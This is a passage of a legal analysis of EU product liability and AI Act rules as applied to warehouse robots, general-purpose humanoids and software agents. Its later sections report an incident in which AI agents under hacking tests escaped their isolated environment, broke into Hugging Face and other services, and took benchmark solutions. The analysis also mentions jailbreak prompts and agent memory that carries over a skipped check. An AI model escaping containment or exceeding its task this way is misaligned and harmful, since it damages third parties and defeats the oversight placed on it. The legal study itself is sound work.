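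Article 11(1)(d) exempts a manufacturer if the defect is due to compliance with legal requirements. This defence is narrow because, under Recital 49, compliance must be "precisely the reason" for the defect. Suppose a law required every warehouse robot to carry a siren of a fixed loudness, and the siren damaged a worker's hearing. The manufacturer could use the defence, because it could not lawfully have sold a robot with a quieter siren.

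Learned functions will rarely qualify. Annex III sets objectives and leaves the design to the manufacturer. It does not, for example, require a camera rather than a laser scanner. Harmonised standards are not compulsory either, even though *James Elliott* treated them as part of EU law, so a manufacturer that followed one was still free to choose a safer design.

### Can a claimant use the robot's decision records?

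Section 1.2.1 requires decision records to be kept for only one year, and "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity to a national authority. A worker injured on 4 March 2030 would have until at least March 2033 to sue. For about the last two of those three years, no one would be legally required to keep the records, which may be her best evidence.

Her right to the records is uncertain even in the first year. The manufacturer would argue that "exclusively" limits the data to one use and so rules out using it in lawsuits. There are sensible reasons for such a limit. Detailed records of a robot's surroundings show what workers do all day, and manufacturers might design robots to record as little as possible if claimants could use every entry. The manufacturer could add that a specific rule about these records prevails over a general right to evidence.

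The worker would reply that Annex III governs how manufacturers build machines, so the word "exclusively" explains why a machine must keep the data and does not limit what a judge may order. Article 9 covers all relevant evidence at the defendant's disposal. It has other protections for confidential information but no exception for these records, even though the EU adopted it more than a year after the Machinery Regulation. Recital 46 also supports her. Under it, courts are to presume a defect if a product lacks the means of logging that the law requires, and it would be odd to keep a complete log secret from her when a missing one would help her case.

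The worker has the better argument, but a national court might well ask the Court of Justice to settle the question. In the meantime she can look for other evidence, such as the evidence of software changes covered by section 1.1.9, which does not restrict who may use it. She can also report the accident to the market surveillance authority, which may request the decision records for their permitted purpose. A finding by the authority that the robot breaches Annex III would support a presumption of defect. National law decides whether she may see the authority's file.

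If the records exist only on the robot, the manufacturer could say that they are at the employer's disposal and not its own, unless it can retrieve them remotely. If the records no longer exist, the consequences depend on why.

| What happened to the records | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| The robot could not make them, although the law required it to | The court presumes a defect, as recital 46 indicates |
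| The robot's software erased them after a month | Probably the same, because the manufacturer did not build in the required storage |
| The manufacturer erased them after a year, before it knew of any accident | No presumption from the erasure alone, but the worker can argue that proof has become excessively difficult |
| The manufacturer erased them after a court ordered disclosure | The court presumes a defect because of the failure to disclose |
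| The law never required them, as with Version A if "self-evolving" excludes frozen models | No presumption from their absence |

Erasure after a year is harder to judge if the manufacturer already knew of the accident. The manufacturer would say that it followed the regulation and can't disclose what it no longer has. The worker would answer that a company that hears of a serious injury should expect a claim. The clause does not specify whether one year is a minimum or a maximum, and data protection law may favour erasing images of workers.

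An automatic presumption of defect would be too harsh on a manufacturer that kept to the prescribed period in good faith. The presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult is a better solution, because the worker would still have to show that a defect was likely. Deliberate destruction deserves a stricter response, but the directive leaves penalties to national law.

Erasing the records can also hurt the manufacturer. Once the court presumes a causal link, the manufacturer has to prove that the worker stepped out too late, and it may be unable to do so without the records. A prudent manufacturer would save the data from every reported collision.

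### The breast implant cases

If the manufacturer is bankrupt, the worker may want to sue the notified body that certified the robot. The directive does not make notified bodies liable, so she would have to rely on national law. The main precedents concern breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design of its gel implants in 2004.

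According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, PIP had been using an unauthorised gel since October 2002. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and the company went into liquidation that month. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain that PIP had used approved and unapproved gel at random, so a woman could find out which she had only by having her implants removed.

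Elisabeth Schmitt, one of the women who had received PIP implants, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland in Germany. She argued that its auditors would have discovered PIP's fraud if they had inspected the company's delivery notes and invoices. The auditors had visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and had never physically inspected the implants. A German district court rejected her claim partly because she had not shown that her implants contained the wrong gel, although she could have had them tested after removal.

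When the case reached Germany's highest civil court, the judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law required of notified bodies. The Court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) found no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check a manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

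The Court also held that notified bodies take part in the procedure to protect the end users of medical devices. But it left the conditions of liability to national law, which may not treat such claims less favourably than similar domestic ones or make compensation practically impossible. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen criticise this as a somewhat artificial separation between a body's duty to protect users and the users' right to compensation when the body fails in that duty. Their criticism is persuasive, because the same conduct by the same body can now lead to compensation in one country and none in another.

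In June 2017 the German court rejected Schmitt's claim because her submissions did not show that TÜV knew or should have known of the problem before she received her implants. French courts had more evidence from the criminal investigation. The auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department, whose records showed no purchases of the approved gel in 2004. Yet PIP made about 20,000 gel implants that year, as many as in the previous three years combined.

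TÜV objected that comparing purchases with production was complex because it involved many materials and products. It also argued that professional auditing standards required only periodic audits and sampling unless there were signs of a problem. The Cour de cassation accepted the appeal court's finding that the discrepancy was itself an obvious anomaly. A surprise visit would have exposed the substitution, and asking the gel's supplier would have confirmed it.

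The French claimants have had mixed success. In February 2021 an appeal court accepted claims from 13,456 women but rejected those of another 6,205 because their documents did not show that they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported an award of €3,000 to each successful claimant. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* notes that other French appeal courts reached very different decisions that year.

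In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had breached its duties but quashed the order to pay compensation. The appeal court had held TÜV responsible for implants certified from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the discrepancy in November 2004. The case went to another appeal court, in Lyon. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two 2024 rulings that again held the certifier could be liable.

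### What this means for bodies that certify learned systems

The Schmitt ruling concerned medical devices, but its reasoning should extend to machinery. Under Article 1, the Machinery Regulation is also meant to protect people's health and safety, expressly including that of professional users. A notified body that certifies a robot's camera system would therefore have to act on evidence that the system may not comply.

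Such evidence would differ from the missing gel purchases. Version B's software log might list six camera models when the body had approved only two. A manufacturer might report perfect detection on test images that it had also used for training. Researchers might publish a weakness in the type of detector that the body had certified. A competent assessor would question each of these, and a body that ignored them could be liable in a country that follows the French approach.

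A notified body's liability can also depend on what it says it has checked. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains an earlier ruling in the PIP litigation, under which auditors who said they had checked the raw-material records should have investigated further. By the same logic, a body that reports reviewing a robot's training data would have trouble explaining why it didn't notice that the data included no crouching workers. This might tempt bodies to review less, but a body that never looked at the data behind a learned safety function would hardly have acted with due diligence.

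These claims still depend on fault. Testing alone can't exclude very rare failures, so a careful certification body that misses one has probably done nothing wrong, even if the manufacturer is strictly liable for the same accident. An audit can also come too late to prevent the harm. One in November 2004 could not have protected a woman who received her implants in 2003. An audit could still prevent harm from a robot already sold, because the manufacturer would have to correct or recall it if the audit revealed a problem.

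Schmitt might also help the worker if the manufacturer wrongly skipped a notified body, for example because it believed that Version A's frozen model did not need one. The worker could argue that this breach should create a presumption of defect, since the assessment exists to protect users. The manufacturer would reply that the test under Article 10 is whether the product meets safety requirements, and that a missing certificate does not make a robot unsafe. The wording favours the manufacturer, but the missing assessment would leave it with less evidence for its defence.

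### One claim from injury to judgment

Suppose a Version C robot has learned from hurried staff to ignore crouching people. On 4 March 2030, three years after it went on sale, it breaks a worker's leg.

1. **March 2030: she identifies the robot.** Her employer's accident report gives the serial number and the manufacturer's name. If the warehouse has 40 identical robots and nobody noted which one hit her, she may be unable to show what that robot had learned. Thousands of PIP claimants failed because they could not establish which product they had.

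2. **April 2030: she asks for the evidence to be kept.** Her lawyer writes to the manufacturer and the employer, asking them to save the decision records, the staff's marks and a copy of the model. If she waits, the robot may have learned something different within weeks, and the law will no longer require the records after 4 March 2031.

3. **October 2030: she sues.** She submits medical reports, a witness statement and messages in which colleagues had complained of late stops. The court finds her claim plausible. With only her own recollection of a sudden impact, she might not have reached this stage.

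4. **January 2031: the court orders disclosure.** The manufacturer objects that the decision records are only for authorities and that the model is a trade secret. The judge rejects the first objection and deals with the second by letting only a court-appointed expert examine the model. Another judge might accept the first objection and leave her to rely on other evidence.

5. **June 2031: the expert reports on the defect.** The fixed part of the robot's software had detected a person 4 metres away, but the learned part cancelled the stop. This demonstrates a breach of section 1.2.1, so the court presumes a defect. The manufacturer submits its certificate, but the notified body had examined the robot before it learned anything in this warehouse. If the records had shown that the robot braked as soon as it could, she would probably have lost here.

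6. **September 2031: the parties argue about causation.** A collision is typical of a robot that ignores people, so the court presumes the causal link. The manufacturer claims that she stepped out too late, but the records put her in the robot's path while it was still 4 metres away, well beyond the 1.05 metres it needed to stop. Without those records, the outcome might depend on whose witness the judge believed.

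7. **November 2031: the manufacturer raises its defences.** It cannot rely on the defect having arisen after sale, or on the development-risk defence, when its own software learned a known kind of bad habit. The compliance defence fails too, because no law required a design in which learning could cancel a stop. The court could still reduce her compensation for her own negligence.

8. **February 2032: the court gives judgment.** It orders the manufacturer to compensate her. If the manufacturer is insolvent and has no insurance that covers the claim, she may recover nothing from it. To recover from the notified body instead, she would have to start again under national law and prove that the body had overlooked a sign that the robot could unlearn its protection.

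## General-purpose AI under these laws: a factory robot and a software agent

The worker's claim against the manufacturer of Version C depended on one narrow function the robot should have performed, stopping for her. It is harder to say what a general-purpose AI model should have done, because it can perform many tasks and companies can build it into many products. Two cases from 2026 test the rules on such models. In one, a general-purpose model controls a humanoid robot in a car factory. In the other, AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task by taking actions themselves, broke into a technology company.

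### A humanoid on the production line

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a "vision-language-action" model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. 凤凰网's Chinese-language report, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), describes a trial with Mercedes-Benz on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into sorted containers. It succeeded 96% of the time. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the whole job while Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

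The trial was a proof of concept, and DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts. If the robot succeeded in 48 of 50, its true success rate could plausibly be from 86% to 99.5%. If it succeeded in 4,800 of 5,000, the range would be about one percentage point wide. The success rate also doesn't measure safety, because putting a bracket in the wrong container injures nobody and a robot that sorts every bracket correctly could still hit a worker.

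Language models not designed for robots can also control them. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which such models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a camera in its head. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra fitted a part onto a cart in all ten attempts, but no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. In all ten navigation episodes, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package. Ten episodes are far too few to support a safety claim, because a robot that failed a quarter of the time would still succeed in all ten about once in 18 tries.

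### How an agent changes without retraining

Before each task in this test, the model had five practice episodes. Artificial Analysis kept only the files the model wrote during them, which could contain notes, memory, code and skills. The model then started each of ten new scenes from a copy of those files. Nobody retrained it, so any benefit from practice had to come from the files.

This is possible because a model's output, *f*(*θ*, *c*), depends on both its numerical settings *θ* and its input *c*. The input consists of the supplier's standing instructions, the user's request, notes from earlier work and the results that connected tools return. Version B of the warehouse robot changes when its manufacturer replaces *θ*, and Version C changes when learning on site adjusts *θ*. An agent's behaviour can change just as much when only *c* changes. If a robot writes in its notes that the sensor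 on line 3 gives false alarms, it may ignore that sensor on every later shift.

This probably counts as continuing to learn under Article 7(2)(c) of the Product Liability Directive, because it doesn't matter where the product stores what it has learned. A new tool can also be a new feature.

The position under the Machinery Regulation is less certain. The narrow reading of "self-evolving behaviour" excludes models that stay fixed after training, as this robot's does. But the term describes the behaviour of a system, and a robot that writes notes and then follows them changes its own behaviour. Points 5 and 6 of Annex I also require "machine learning approaches". A manufacturer could argue that writing a note is not machine learning, but this argument is weak because a machine-learned model both writes and interprets the note. Even the narrow reading should therefore cover a robot with a fixed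 model if its safety functions depend on a memory the robot can edit.

Notes have one advantage over retrained settings because an inspector can read them and staff can delete a bad one. This makes it easier to meet the duty to keep the machine correctable. But a reader still can't be sure how the model will apply a note. Like Version C's learned changes, a note the robot wrote itself might not appear in the version log, so the manufacturer should save the notes as well as the model.

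Under the liability directive, much depends on who made the change.

| What changes | Who changes it | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The supplier | An update within the supplier's control |
| Memory | The agent, during use | Learning that the supplier planned for, so not normally a substantial modification |
| A tool that the supplier provides | The supplier | A component or connected service for whose defects the supplier is liable |
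| A tool that the customer connects | The customer | Normally outside the supplier's control, though the agent's design must allow for foreseeable effects |
| A request to do a job | The user | Ordinary use or misuse of the product, not a modification |

The boundary between the last row and the others is not always clear. Telling an agent once to skip a check is use. But if the agent saves the instruction and skips the check for the next user as well, the supplier's memory function has made one person's request a lasting property of the product, and the second user can fairly argue that the agent is defective.

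### The "defined task" of a machine that takes instructions

A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its "defined task and movement space". That duty was written for machines with a fixed purpose, which a general-purpose humanoid may not have. The Machinery Regulation also defines machinery by reference to "a specific application", so a manufacturer might argue that a robot with hundreds of uses is not machinery. Courts are unlikely to accept this argument, since it would exempt the most versatile machines from rules that apply to simple machines such as a bench drill.

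It makes more sense to require someone to specify the application before the robot starts work. A maker that sells the robot for sorting brackets has done so. If the maker sells it with no stated use and a car company sets it up to sort brackets, the car company could become the manufacturer of a machine for its own use. Calling the work a trial would not change this, because the regulation's research exemption is for machines built for research and used temporarily in laboratories, and a working production line is not a laboratory.

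A problem arises when staff can give the robot new jobs in ordinary language. The planning model in DeepMind's July 2026 series, Gemini Robotics ER 2, already allowed this, according to SiliconANGLE. It could support tasks with hundreds of steps, divide a chore among several robots and use Google Search to clarify parts of a request. If the manufacturer defined the robot's task as "whatever the operator asks", nothing the robot did on request could exceed the limit. The duty also concerns the control system, so the manufacturer cannot rely on operators to make only safe requests.

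One solution is a menu of jobs that the manufacturer has assessed. A fixed program checks each request against the menu and refuses anything that isn't on it, such as a supervisor's typed request to "wipe up the oil under the press". This satisfies the rule but gives up much of the benefit of a general-purpose model. The manufacturer could instead let the model decide whether a request falls within the task. The robot would be more flexible, but its compliance would depend on the same learned judgement that the rule is supposed to limit.

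DeepMind has published some evidence on how well models resist dangerous requests. Its ASIMOV-Jailbreak test contains several hundred prompts that disguise such requests as normal ones. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of these attacks, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2, and notes that the higher score does not belong to Robotics 2.5. A 99.5% success rate is less reassuring here than it would be for a brake, because brake failures are largely random, while a person who finds a prompt that works can use it again.

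Fixed limits on speed, force and reach work whatever the robot is asked to do, but they allow an arm to make the same movement with a bracket or an open tin of solvent. The task definition should therefore specify what the robot may handle, and the factory should keep everything else out of its reach. The robot's movement zone also needs a margin around it, because a humanoid 1.7 metres tall that topples at the edge can hit someone well outside the zone.

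### Can a conventional safety system avoid outside assessment?

A manufacturer may prefer to keep the general-purpose model out of the safety functions. For example, laser scanners could monitor the area around the humanoid, and a conventional safety controller could slow the robot when someone approaches and stop it if they come closer. The model would decide which bracket to pick up but could not override the controller. Because the model would not ensure a safety function, point 6 of Annex I would not apply. Humanoids are on neither of the annex's lists, so the manufacturer could assess the whole robot itself. The AI requirements due by August 2028 would not apply to the model either, because they cover only products that need outside assessment.

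This design works under both readings of "self-evolving behaviour" and is probably the best available today. An outside assessment is rightly no longer required, because people no longer rely on the model for protection. But the manufacturer's risk assessment has to show that the conventional system covers every hazard, and this is difficult to show for a humanoid for two reasons.

A wheeled robot is usually safe once it stops. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so cutting the power could drop it onto the person the scanner has just detected. It needs a working balance controller to stop safely, and if that controller is a trained model, part of the safety function is learned after all. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes teaching robots to control their entire body "from feet to fingertips", which suggests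 that this problem will become more common. In the Mercedes-Benz trial, Robotics 2.5 controlled only the arms and hands. A manufacturer could also avoid the problem by mounting the upper body on a stable base.

Other hazards depend on what the robot is doing. A scanner can detect a person but not that the robot is about to balance a heavy part on the edge of a shelf. If the manufacturer relies on the model to place parts securely because it has learned to, or to refuse dangerous requests, it is using the model as a protective measure. The model then serves a safety function, and the case for outside assessment applies again. The manufacturer can avoid this with physical measures, such as deep containers and a raised edge on the shelf, but it needs to know the task to choose them, so a menu of assessed jobs helps here too.

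### The model supplier and the robot maker

Suppose a humanoid robot sold in 2027 turns with a bracket in its hand and breaks a worker's wrist. If a defect in the model made the robot defective, the worker can claim compensation from either the robot maker or the model supplier, as with the warehouse robot's licensed detector. She has reason to sue both, because she can demand evidence under Article 9 only from the companies she sues, and the robot maker may know little about how the supplier trained the model.

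The two companies may disagree about whose product was defective, especially if one has retrained the other's model. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of post-training (further training of an existing model) had improved performance significantly, and that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). If the supplier does the post-training, the resulting model is clearly its product. If the robot maker does it, the supplier may argue that the model was safe when supplied. That argument is unlikely to succeed if the supplier authorised the post-training, because the modification then remains within its control.

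The supplier would have a better defence if the defect came from the robot's design or the robot maker's instructions. For example, the robot maker might have asked for faster arm movements and supplied training recordings in which nobody reached into the bins. If the model did what those instructions required, the robot maker alone should be liable.

If a robot maker connects a general language model to a humanoid, a supplier that never intended the model for robots can argue that it was safe for writing letters and code. But the directive takes account of reasonably foreseeable use, and robot control is hard to call unforeseeable after Artificial Analysis published a ranking of models that do it. A clear statement that the model is unsuitable for controlling machines near people would help the supplier, because it affects what a robot maker may expect. It would help much less if the supplier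 also advertised the model's robotics scores.

Once one company has compensated the worker, it can seek a contribution from the other under national law. The directive expressly allows a manufacturer to waive this right against a micro or small enterprise that supplied defective software, but Google is too large to qualify. National law determines whether a large model supplier can obtain the same protection by contract, and a robot maker with few alternative suppliers may have to accept such a term. The worker could still sue the supplier directly despite the waiver.

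### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The second case involves only software. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The system gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement.

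At that point Hugging Face did not know who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on a benchmark of hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and took the benchmark's solutions from Hugging Face's production database. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI added that it had never intended to release the prototype and that the models had also entered four accounts on four other services. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal Labs, another technology company, said OpenAI's agent had accessed its systems as well.

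Hugging Face had complained to law enforcement, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint after OpenAI's announcement. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents. On 2 August, shortly after the intrusion, the Commission's AI Office gained its powers to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, said in an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that about three weeks later the Commission sent requests for information. He cited a media report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had received them.

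### Was there a product, and was it defective?

The new liability directive does not cover an intrusion in July 2026, because it applies only to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Suppose the same events happened in July 2027.

The agents would count as products because they are software. It is less clear whether OpenAI had placed them on the market. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and OpenAI had not supplied the prototype to anyone. If customers could already use GPT-5.6 Sol, Hugging Face could argue that at least that model was on the market. OpenAI would answer that it had not sold the product that caused the damage, because the copies in its test had fewer safeguards than those its customers used.

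Hugging Face could argue instead that OpenAI had put the agents into service. The directive defines this as first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and it treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. OpenAI is a business and used the agents to measure what its models could do. But a company tests a product on its own computers before deciding that it is ready for use. If the computers are in the United States, it is also doubtful that the first use was in the EU, even if the agents later reached a European server.

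OpenAI has the better argument on the wording, but the result is awkward. The directive would protect a worker injured by a humanoid robot during a trial in a customer's factory, but probably not a patient injured when an agent escaped from a test and disrupted a hospital's equipment, even though the public has no more control over the test than over the trial.

A defect would be easier to establish. People are entitled to expect that software will not break into strangers' computers. OpenAI had told its models to look for ways to hack, but only within the test, and a safe agent stays within the limits of its task. If a court had already accepted that this version was in service, its missing safeguards would not excuse OpenAI either.

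The maker of the third-party software through which the models escaped could also face a claim. The directive takes cybersecurity into account when assessing defects, and it does not reduce a manufacturer's liability because someone else exploited a weakness. The flaw was previously unknown, so the software maker might plead the development-risk defence. A claimant would reply that the flaw was discoverable because AI models had discovered it. This reply is strong if a model available to the software maker could have found the flaw, but weaker if only OpenAI's secret prototype could, because the defence depends on accessible knowledge.

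### Why most of the damage falls outside the directive

Even if Hugging Face won all these arguments, it could not recover anything under the directive, because it is a company and only natural persons can claim. The directive also does not cover most of its known losses. Staff time, rebuilt systems and specialists' fees are pure financial losses, meaning they do not result from injury or from damage to property or data that the directive protects.

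An individual whose account the agents entered would also have trouble claiming under the directive, which covers the destruction or corruption of private data but not reading or copying it. OpenAI stated that the models only read data in two of the four accounts and used the others to store data and relay traffic. Data protection law provides a separate right to compensation for breaches of privacy.

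The table shows how the directive would treat other harm from a defective agent that is already on the market.

| What the agent does | Can the injured person claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Disables a medical device and injures a patient | Yes |
| Deletes a family's only copy of its photographs | Yes, for the resulting financial loss |
| Deletes the photographs when a free backup exists | Probably not, because the family has lost no money |
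| Publishes the photographs | No, unless someone suffers medically recognised psychological harm |
| Deletes a small company's customer database | No, because the data are professional |
| Sends €5,000 of a consumer's savings to the wrong account | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The boundary can produce odd results. Article 6 covers all material losses that result from covered damage. Suppose an agent destroys the only copy of the key to €5,000 in cryptocurrency that a man keeps for private purposes. He has lost private data and can arguably recover the €5,000. If the agent instead sends the cryptocurrency to a stranger, the man loses the same amount but probably can't recover anything under the directive, because the data are intact.

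These limits matter more for software agents than for robots. A defective robot mostly injures people or damages objects, harms that product liability law has long covered. An agent that books travel, writes code or manages accounts is more likely to lose money or business data. Much of the harm such agents are likely to cause therefore falls outside the directive, even though it now expressly covers software.

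### What national fault law might add

Hugging Face could still sue for negligence under national law. EU courts normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs. Hugging Face is an American company, so American law might govern much of its loss. For a European victim, the outcome would depend on the country. French law allows compensation for almost any loss caused by fault, including financial loss. Germany's general rule on negligence protects listed interests such as health and property, but not money as such. A German company whose data the agents had deleted might argue that its property was damaged, but a company that had only paid for an investigation would have a weaker claim.

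A claimant would also have to prove that OpenAI had been careless. OpenAI could respond that the environment was isolated and that nobody had known about the flaw. But it was testing the models' ability to break into computers, so an escape attempt was foreseeable, and the models' weaker safeguards made stronger containment necessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) could be important evidence, because a company that has seen warning signs has a duty to respond to them. The article describes agents gaining administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. If OpenAI knew of such an event before the breach, it would have trouble arguing that the escape was a surprise.

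Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Intent would matter in a criminal case, but negligence does not require it. OpenAI might argue that weaknesses in Hugging Face's own data processing had let the agents in, and that a court should therefore reduce any compensation.

Hugging Face would find it easier than the warehouse worker to prove what had happened, because it had a log of more than 17,000 events and OpenAI had publicly accepted that its models were responsible. A small business whose account an agent had briefly used might have neither kind of evidence. It might never learn that an AI agent was involved, or whose agent it was.

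### Could a breach of the AI Act create a presumption of defect?

Article 53 of the AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires suppliers to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

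Most duties in Article 53, such as the duty to have a copyright policy, are not safety requirements meant to prevent the claimant's damage, so breaching them would not create a presumption of defect under the liability directive. The duty to inform other companies is closer to a safety requirement because it covers a model's capabilities and limitations. If a supplier failed to mention that its model often misjudges how far a robot's arm extends, an injured worker could argue that the duty exists partly to prevent such accidents. The supplier would reply that the duty concerns documents, and that the presumption depends on whether the product itself complies.

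Article 55 gives the claimant a stronger argument, because systemic risks include serious effects on public health and safety. If a supplier released an agent that could attack hospital systems and did nothing to reduce that risk, an injured patient could reasonably argue that the agent breached a safety requirement meant to protect people like her. But Article 55 regulates the supplier's conduct and concerns risks that can spread widely, whereas the presumption was designed for requirements on products. A court could reasonably decide either way in that case, but the argument would probably fail for an ordinary accident with one robot.

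The claimant would face the same obstacle under both laws. The Act would also be difficult to apply to an internal prototype, because it generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

The code of practice for general-purpose models, which suppliers can use to show that they comply with the Act, is voluntary, so it is even less likely to create a presumption. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the code's commitment on who within a company must manage systemic risk. Suppliers that follow the code must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Failing to assign these responsibilities does not in itself make a product defective, but in a negligence case it would be damaging evidence if nobody at the company had been responsible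 for acting on a warning.

The robot maker does not easily take on the model supplier's duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. A few weeks of post-training would probably use far less, and changing an agent's notes or tools involves no training. The robot maker is still liable for its robot, but a claimant could not normally accuse it of breaching Article 53 or 55.

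### Terms that leave the loss with the customer

Contracts matter more when the directive does not cover a loss. On 13 October 2026 the bank JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an AI agent their login details would bear the resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The article contrasts this with the position of companies that develop an agent or sell it under their own brand. Under the directive, they cannot contract out of liability to an injured person, but this protection does not cover lost money.

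Suppose a man in Lyon gives an agent access to his bank account so that it can pay his bills, and it pays €5,000 to a fraudster who sent a false invoice. EU payment law generally requires a bank to refund payments that the customer did not authorise, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank would argue that the man authorised the payment by giving the agent his login details, or that handing them over was grossly negligent. The first argument is plausible if he told the agent to pay whatever invoices arrived, but weaker if he told it to pay only his landlord and the electricity company.

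He might have more success with a claim against the agent's supplier. EU consumer law entitles him to a working digital service, and an agent that can't recognise an obvious fraud may fall short of that. He could then demand a correction, a lower price or the end of the contract. Those remedies might return a €20 subscription fee, but whether he can recover the €5,000 depends on national law. The supplier's terms may exclude such losses or limit them to what he paid. A court can refuse to enforce an unfair term against a consumer, and a term that removes all the supplier's responsibility for the agent's main task would be open to challenge. Business customers have less protection, so a company whose agent paid the same invoice would be more likely to be bound by the limit it had agreed to.

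## Proposals for AI liability rules, from the 2022 directive to 2026

If an AI agent deletes a company's data or sends a consumer's savings to the wrong account, the victim has to rely on national law, which usually requires proof that someone was careless. In September 2022 the European Commission tried to make such claims easier by proposing an AI Liability Directive alongside the new Product Liability Directive. It withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025. Since the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, politicians in Brussels and Washington have argued about who should pay when an AI agent causes harm.

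### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The 2022 proposal left each country's definition of fault alone and gave claimants two kinds of help with proof.

One proposed disclosure rule would let a court order a company that supplied or used a high-risk AI system to hand over evidence about it. A claimant could request this even before suing, if the claim was plausible and she had already tried to get the evidence herself. If the company disobeyed the order, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care.

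The other was a presumption of causation. A company's mistake in training a model and the model's later failure are hard to connect, because nobody can read the reason for the failure in the model's settings. The claimant would have had to prove three things:

- The defendant breached a duty meant to protect against the damage that occurred.
- The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI system did or failed to do.
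- The system's output, or its failure to produce one, led to the damage.

The court would then presume that the breach had caused the output, unless the defendant proved otherwise. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would apply only where the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

Suppose the warehouse robot fails to detect a worker pushing a trolley and knocks the trolley into the racking. The warehouse company cannot claim for the racking under the Product Liability Directive, but the withdrawn proposal would have helped it sue the manufacturer for negligence. If the camera system was high-risk and the company proved that the manufacturer had breached the AI Act by training it on too few images of people with trolleys, the company would not have had to prove that more such images would have prevented the damage.

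| | Proposed AI Liability Directive | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | Anyone, including companies | Natural persons |
| Against whom | Anyone at fault, including a company that uses the AI system | Mainly manufacturers and importers |
| For which losses | Whatever national fault law compensates | Injury, some property and private data |
| Must the claimant prove fault? | Yes, with some help | No, but she must prove a defect |
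| Disclosure | High-risk AI only, but possible before suing | Any product, but only after suing |

In its 2025 work programme, the Commission said it was withdrawing the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Stanciuc sees the decision as part of a wider drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The Product Liability Directive had also weakened the case for the proposal, since injured people would no longer need to prove fault against a manufacturer. But that directive does not cover losses suffered by companies, most financial losses, or harm caused by a careless user of a sound product. In a 2024 study for Parliament's research service, the law professor Philipp Hacker had recommended widening the proposal into a regulation on software liability that combined strict and fault-based rules.

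### Parliament's debate of October 2026

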